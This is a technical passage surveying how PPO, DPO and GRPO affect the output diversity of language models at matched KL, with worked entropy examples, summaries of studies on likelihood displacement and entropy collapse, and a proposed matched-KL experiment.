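None of these results gives a KL at which one method generally overtakes another. Tang and colleagues note that KLs are not comparable even between their own policies of different sizes, because each size has its own SFT model. A claim such as "DPO is better below 10 nats" would therefore apply only to one reference model, task and response length.

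DPO doesn't always train on a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method becomes effectively online if its dataset is repeatedly updated with new samples from the policy. DPO run this way differs from PPO mainly in its loss, so the evidence against fixed datasets doesn't apply to it.

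## Output diversity of PPO and DPO at matched KL

No published study appears to have compared the output diversity of PPO and DPO at the same realised KL. In theory, the two methods would produce the same policy if both reached the best policy for the same reward, reference model and KL limit, because only one policy lies at each point of the frontier. Any difference in practice must therefore arise because the methods optimise different rewards, divide the same average KL differently among prompts, or fall short of the frontier in different ways.

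### Different effective rewards

PPO and DPO can optimise different rewards even when PPO's scores and DPO's pairs come from the same reward model, because a pair records only which response is better. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored responses to chat requests with a single reward model, then used the raw scores for GRPO and pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for DPO. DPO treats a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 the same as one scored 0.51 and 0.50, but for GRPO the first gap is 80 times as large.

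Labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model would preserve the size of the gap, because the better response would win 69% of the time in the first pair and 50.2% in the second.

Different rewards can produce very different diversity at the same KL. In the earlier example with one common answer and fifty rarer ones, a reward that favours the common answer and a reward that favours the rarer ones can both give a KL of 0.69 nats, but with entropies of 0 and 3.9 nats respectively. Some PPO code also adds an entropy bonus, which changes the target in the same way as Slocum and colleagues' method does for DPO.

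### The same average KL, divided differently among prompts

Suppose a test has two prompts. For prompt 1, the reference model gives one answer half the time and shares the rest equally among a million others. For prompt 2, it gives each of ten answers equally often. One policy always gives the common answer to prompt 1 and leaves prompt 2 unchanged. A second policy leaves prompt 1 unchanged and keeps five of the ten answers to prompt 2.

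| Policy | KL on prompts 1 and 2 | Average KL | Entropy on prompts 1 and 2 | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes prompt 1 | 0.69, 0 | 0.35 | 0, 2.30 | 1.15 |
| Changes prompt 2 | 0, 0.69 | 0.35 | 7.60, 1.61 | 4.61 |

If the PPO and DPO policies also earn the same average reward, they occupy the same point on a reward–KL plot. Matching the average KL therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

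Even policies with the same average entropy can differ in how their diversity is spread across prompts. Suppose two prompts each have ten equally likely answers under the reference model. A policy with a KL of 1.15 nats on each prompt keeps the equivalent of 3.2 answers per prompt. A policy with a KL of 2.30 nats on the first prompt and zero on the second keeps one answer on the first and all ten on the second, an average of 5.5. Both policies have an average entropy of 1.15 nats, but the second has the higher average number of answers even though it has collapsed completely on one prompt.

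The best policy diverges more from the reference model (in KL) on prompts where doing so brings more reward, whereas DPO with noise-free labels pushes equally hard whether the reward gap between two responses is trivial or large.

Offline and online training can also differ in which prompts they learn from. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, a prompt gave no training signal to DPO or GRPO if all sampled answers were right or all were wrong. An offline dataset fixes the usable prompts before training. In online training, a prompt becomes usable when the model starts to solve it and stops being usable once the model always solves it.

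### Falling short of the frontier

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that a version of the DPO loss based on reward scores corresponds to the forward KL from the best policy π\*, KL(π\* || π), while the KL-penalised objective corresponds to the reverse KL, KL(π || π\*). A policy that can't match π\* exactly should therefore cover more of the good responses when trained with DPO, along with some bad ones, and concentrate on fewer good responses when trained with PPO.

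This predicts more diversity from DPO, but there are two reasons to doubt it. A simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the contrast disappears when the policy is flexible enough to match its target. The forward KL also averages over responses from π\*, and the DPO loss does not control responses missing from the dataset.

### Where the probability goes in DPO

DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability, and they examine which responses become more likely instead.

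The experiment used a single prompt with a one-token reply. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, each model was trained with DPO on one pair of tokens. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point, over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
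|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, several spellings of "yes" |

In the first row, the displacement is harmless because the reply still means yes. Yet the drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.03 alone requires a KL of at least 4.3 nats. If one other spelling took nearly all the lost probability, the entropy would stay close to zero. If three shared it equally, the entropy would rise to 1.2 nats. In both cases, the replies would be no more diverse in meaning.

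In the last row, training a model to prefer "No" made it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues explain this by the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Suppose each token has a vector of two numbers, one for how affirmative it is and one for some other property:

Yes = (1, 1), No = (−1, 1), Never = (−1.5, 0.5)

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels what they have in common and leaves (0.5, 0.5). Training moves the model's internal state in this direction, and each token's score changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with (0.5, 0.5). The inner product is +1 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −0.5 for "Never". The loss falls because "No" now leads "Never" by more, but the score for "Yes" rises the most.

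For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal states. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs, each subset with a different level of similarity. The more similar the two responses in a pair were, the more probability the preferred response lost. On the least similar pairs, the preferred responses became more likely.

The effect can make models less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two responses were least similar prevented the drop.

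If Llama had refused every prompt at its average rate, the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying would have risen from 0.57 to 0.64 nats, which might have appeared as an improvement in a diversity score.

### Why displacement can widen or narrow a policy

DPO's effect on entropy depends partly on how likely the rejected response was. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely output moves probability to the most likely one.

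The effect follows from the softmax function, which turns scores (logits) into probabilities. A gradient step of size η that lowers one token's log-probability reduces its logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raises the logit of every other token by η times that other token's probability. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gain the most. The table shows one step with η = 2.

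| Token | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.749 | 0.287 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.206 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Token D starts with only 0.1% of the probability, but pushing it down raises A by 15 percentage points, almost all of which comes from B and C. Pushing down the most common token instead raises the entropy slightly.

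While the two responses in a DPO pair share the same preceding text, the upward push on one token and the downward push on the other cancel these side effects. After the responses diverge, the pushes apply to different contexts, and squeezing can occur within the rejected response. Because the model's parameters are shared across contexts, this can also change its probabilities on other text.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), training Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 nats and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while raising that of the most likely output by 5.85. The paper's proposed method lowers the probability of rejected responses less aggressively once they are very unlikely. *MaPPO* (2025) also lowers it less aggressively, by using prior knowledge about the responses.

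In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. A slightly lower likelihood of the preferred responses was associated with more diverse output and better generalisation. When the likelihood fell further, the entropy among the ten most likely next tokens began to drop, a sign that quality was about to decline. This entropy is only a proxy for per-input diversity because it doesn't compare whole responses.

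DPO does not always cause displacement. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics, where each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, the preferred responses did not lose much probability.

### How training on its own samples narrows a policy

PPO rarely lowers the probability of very unlikely responses, because it rarely samples them. A response with a probability of one in a million can appear in every pass through a DPO dataset, but PPO will almost never sample it. *SPS* (2026) argues that the same squeezing occurs when reinforcement learning does lower the probability of unlikely sequences.

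PPO loses diversity differently, through the drift towards common answers described earlier. Recent measurements come mostly from GRPO. In *CE-GPPO* (2025), plain GRPO ended with an entropy of about 0.06. With an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell to the same value more slowly, while a coefficient of 0.003 made entropy explode and damaged performance.

How fast entropy collapses depends on details unrelated to the objective. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that entropy fell faster with four updates per batch of samples than with one. In *GRPODropout* (2026), removing 12.1% of the sampled responses from the updates left entropy 256% and 446% higher than GRPO's at the end of training, and average accuracy rose by 1.55 percentage points. A small share of samples therefore seems to cause much of the narrowing. Two PPO or GRPO implementations could differ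 in diversity by as much as PPO and DPO do.

### DPO and GRPO from the same starting model

Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, although it uses GRPO instead of PPO. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same prompts and reward source for each task. Offline DPO trained on responses collected in advance. Online DPO generated new responses after every update, and semi-online DPO did so every 5 to 100 updates.

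On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. Average next-token entropy collapsed in every online and semi-online mathematics run, regardless of the loss. It fell less in the chat runs, where a reward model supplied the scores.

This suggests that training on fresh samples matters more for entropy than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Offline DPO showed no entropy collapse, but Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, which in offline training did not come from the current policy. They note that the policy's own entropy may have fallen undetected.

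The experiment does not compare the methods at matched KL. On mathematics, DPO used β = 0.1 and GRPO used 0.001, and the online DPO runs periodically updated their reference model while GRPO kept it fixed. The paper does not report the realised KLs. Next-token entropy also can't show whether the models lost solution methods or only varied wording.

### Diversity among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared released models on effective semantic diversity, which is diversity among outputs of sufficient quality. For code, they wrote 108 open-ended prompts that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs on all test inputs without errors and returns a result. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the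 same results. For 100 story prompts, a language model judged quality and similarity.

The table gives effect sizes (Cohen's d), which are differences in average score divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the model named second scored higher. "Raw diversity" measures diversity regardless of quality, using embeddings for code and the judge's similarity ratings for stories.

| Comparison | Code: validity | Code: effective diversity | Code: raw diversity | Stories: quality | Stories: effective diversity | Stories: raw diversity |
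|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | 0.51 | 0.39 | −1.52 | 1.52 | 0.96 | −1.61 |
| SFT and RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.29 | 5.79 | 2.76 | −4.67 |
| DPO and RL | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.40 |

Raw diversity fell after both DPO and RL, but effective diversity rose because more outputs were good. The valid programs from preference-tuned models were more repetitive than those from SFT models, but a user who needs many usable programs may still be better off with a preference-tuned model.

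The code score is flawed because the published formula counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so some of the measured diversity can come from failures. For example, a model that writes 16 identical valid programs and 16 that crash scores 0.52, the same as a model that writes 16 valid programs of each of two kinds. This matters less when comparing DPO with RL, because their validity rates hardly differed.

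For code, the difference in effective diversity between DPO and RL was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). For stories, RL scored higher (p = 0.025), but this is weak evidence because the study made dozens of comparisons. The comparison apparently uses nine pairs of scores, from three RL models under three prompt formats.

Shypula and colleagues' result shows what an additional RL stage did to a DPO model, not how PPO and DPO compare as alternatives. They label each model by the most aggressive method in its training, so a model that went through DPO and then PPO counts as PPO. They also avoided pairing models from different developers, which leaves the Tülu 3 family, where RL followed DPO. The design did not match KL, reward, reference model or training data between the stages.

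### Stories after each training stage

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) measured diversity after SFT, DPO and RLVR in OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They generated 50 stories for each of 53 Reddit story prompts, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, so that the base models would also write stories. These openings add some variety to every model's output and may hide part of any collapse in diversity.

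Diversity fell after SFT and again after DPO, while RLVR had little further effect. The fall after DPO was especially steep in recall, the share of human stories close to at least one generated story in an embedding space. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that DPO is the main cause of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that in Olmo 3, SFT removed more diversity than DPO did.

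This is good evidence that a DPO stage can make stories much less diverse, but it doesn't show that PPO would have reduced diversity less, because the study includes no PPO run on the same preferences. RLVR came after DPO and rewarded checkable answers, so there is little reason to expect it to have changed how the models write stories. Peeperkorn and colleagues did not report KL, and the stages had different rewards, data and starting models.

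### A test with matched KL

Wang and colleagues report that f-DPO gains more alignment per unit of divergence than PPO, but their conclusions about diversity compare different divergences within DPO. A direct test of PPO against DPO would need the following design.

All runs start from one SFT model, which also serves as the fixed reference. The reward is a known function or a large reward model that stands in for human judgement. PPO trains on this reward directly. DPO trains on pairs of responses whose preference labels are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model under the same reward, so both methods have the same optimal policy at the same β. The DPO runs should include an offline version, with pairs from the SFT model, and an online version, with pairs from the current policy. PPO and online DPO then differ mainly in their loss, and the two DPO versions differ in their data.

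The researchers train each method at several values of β, with several random seeds, and save checkpoints. For every test prompt, they estimate the policy's KL from the reference model, using samples drawn from the policy at temperature 1 without cutting off improbable tokens. They plot diversity against KL separately for each prompt and compare the methods at fixed KL values such as 2, 5 and 10 nats. One of the methods may never reach a given KL on some prompts, so the results should include the number of prompts in each comparison.

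If no checkpoint has the required KL, sampling from a mixture of the policy and the reference model can reach it. Peeperkorn and colleagues make stories more varied by averaging the log-probabilities of a chat model and its base at each token. Averaging the log-probabilities of whole responses equally between the optimal policy for β and its reference gives the optimal policy for 2β. This is only approximate when sampling token by token, so the main result should come from trained checkpoints.

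At each KL, the test needs the reward and three measures of what the policy has kept:

- the entropy of whole responses, which the next-token probabilities already computed for the KL also provide
- diversity of meaning among good responses to the same prompt, for example with the Vendi score
- coverage, measured as the share of the reference model's good responses that have become at least 100 times rarer, together with pass@k where answers are checkable.

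At small KLs, reweighting samples from the reference model by exp(r/β) can also give an estimate of the objective's optimal policy. If PPO and DPO achieve the same reward at the same KL but differ in entropy, comparing both with this estimate shows which has lost diversity that the optimal policy retains.
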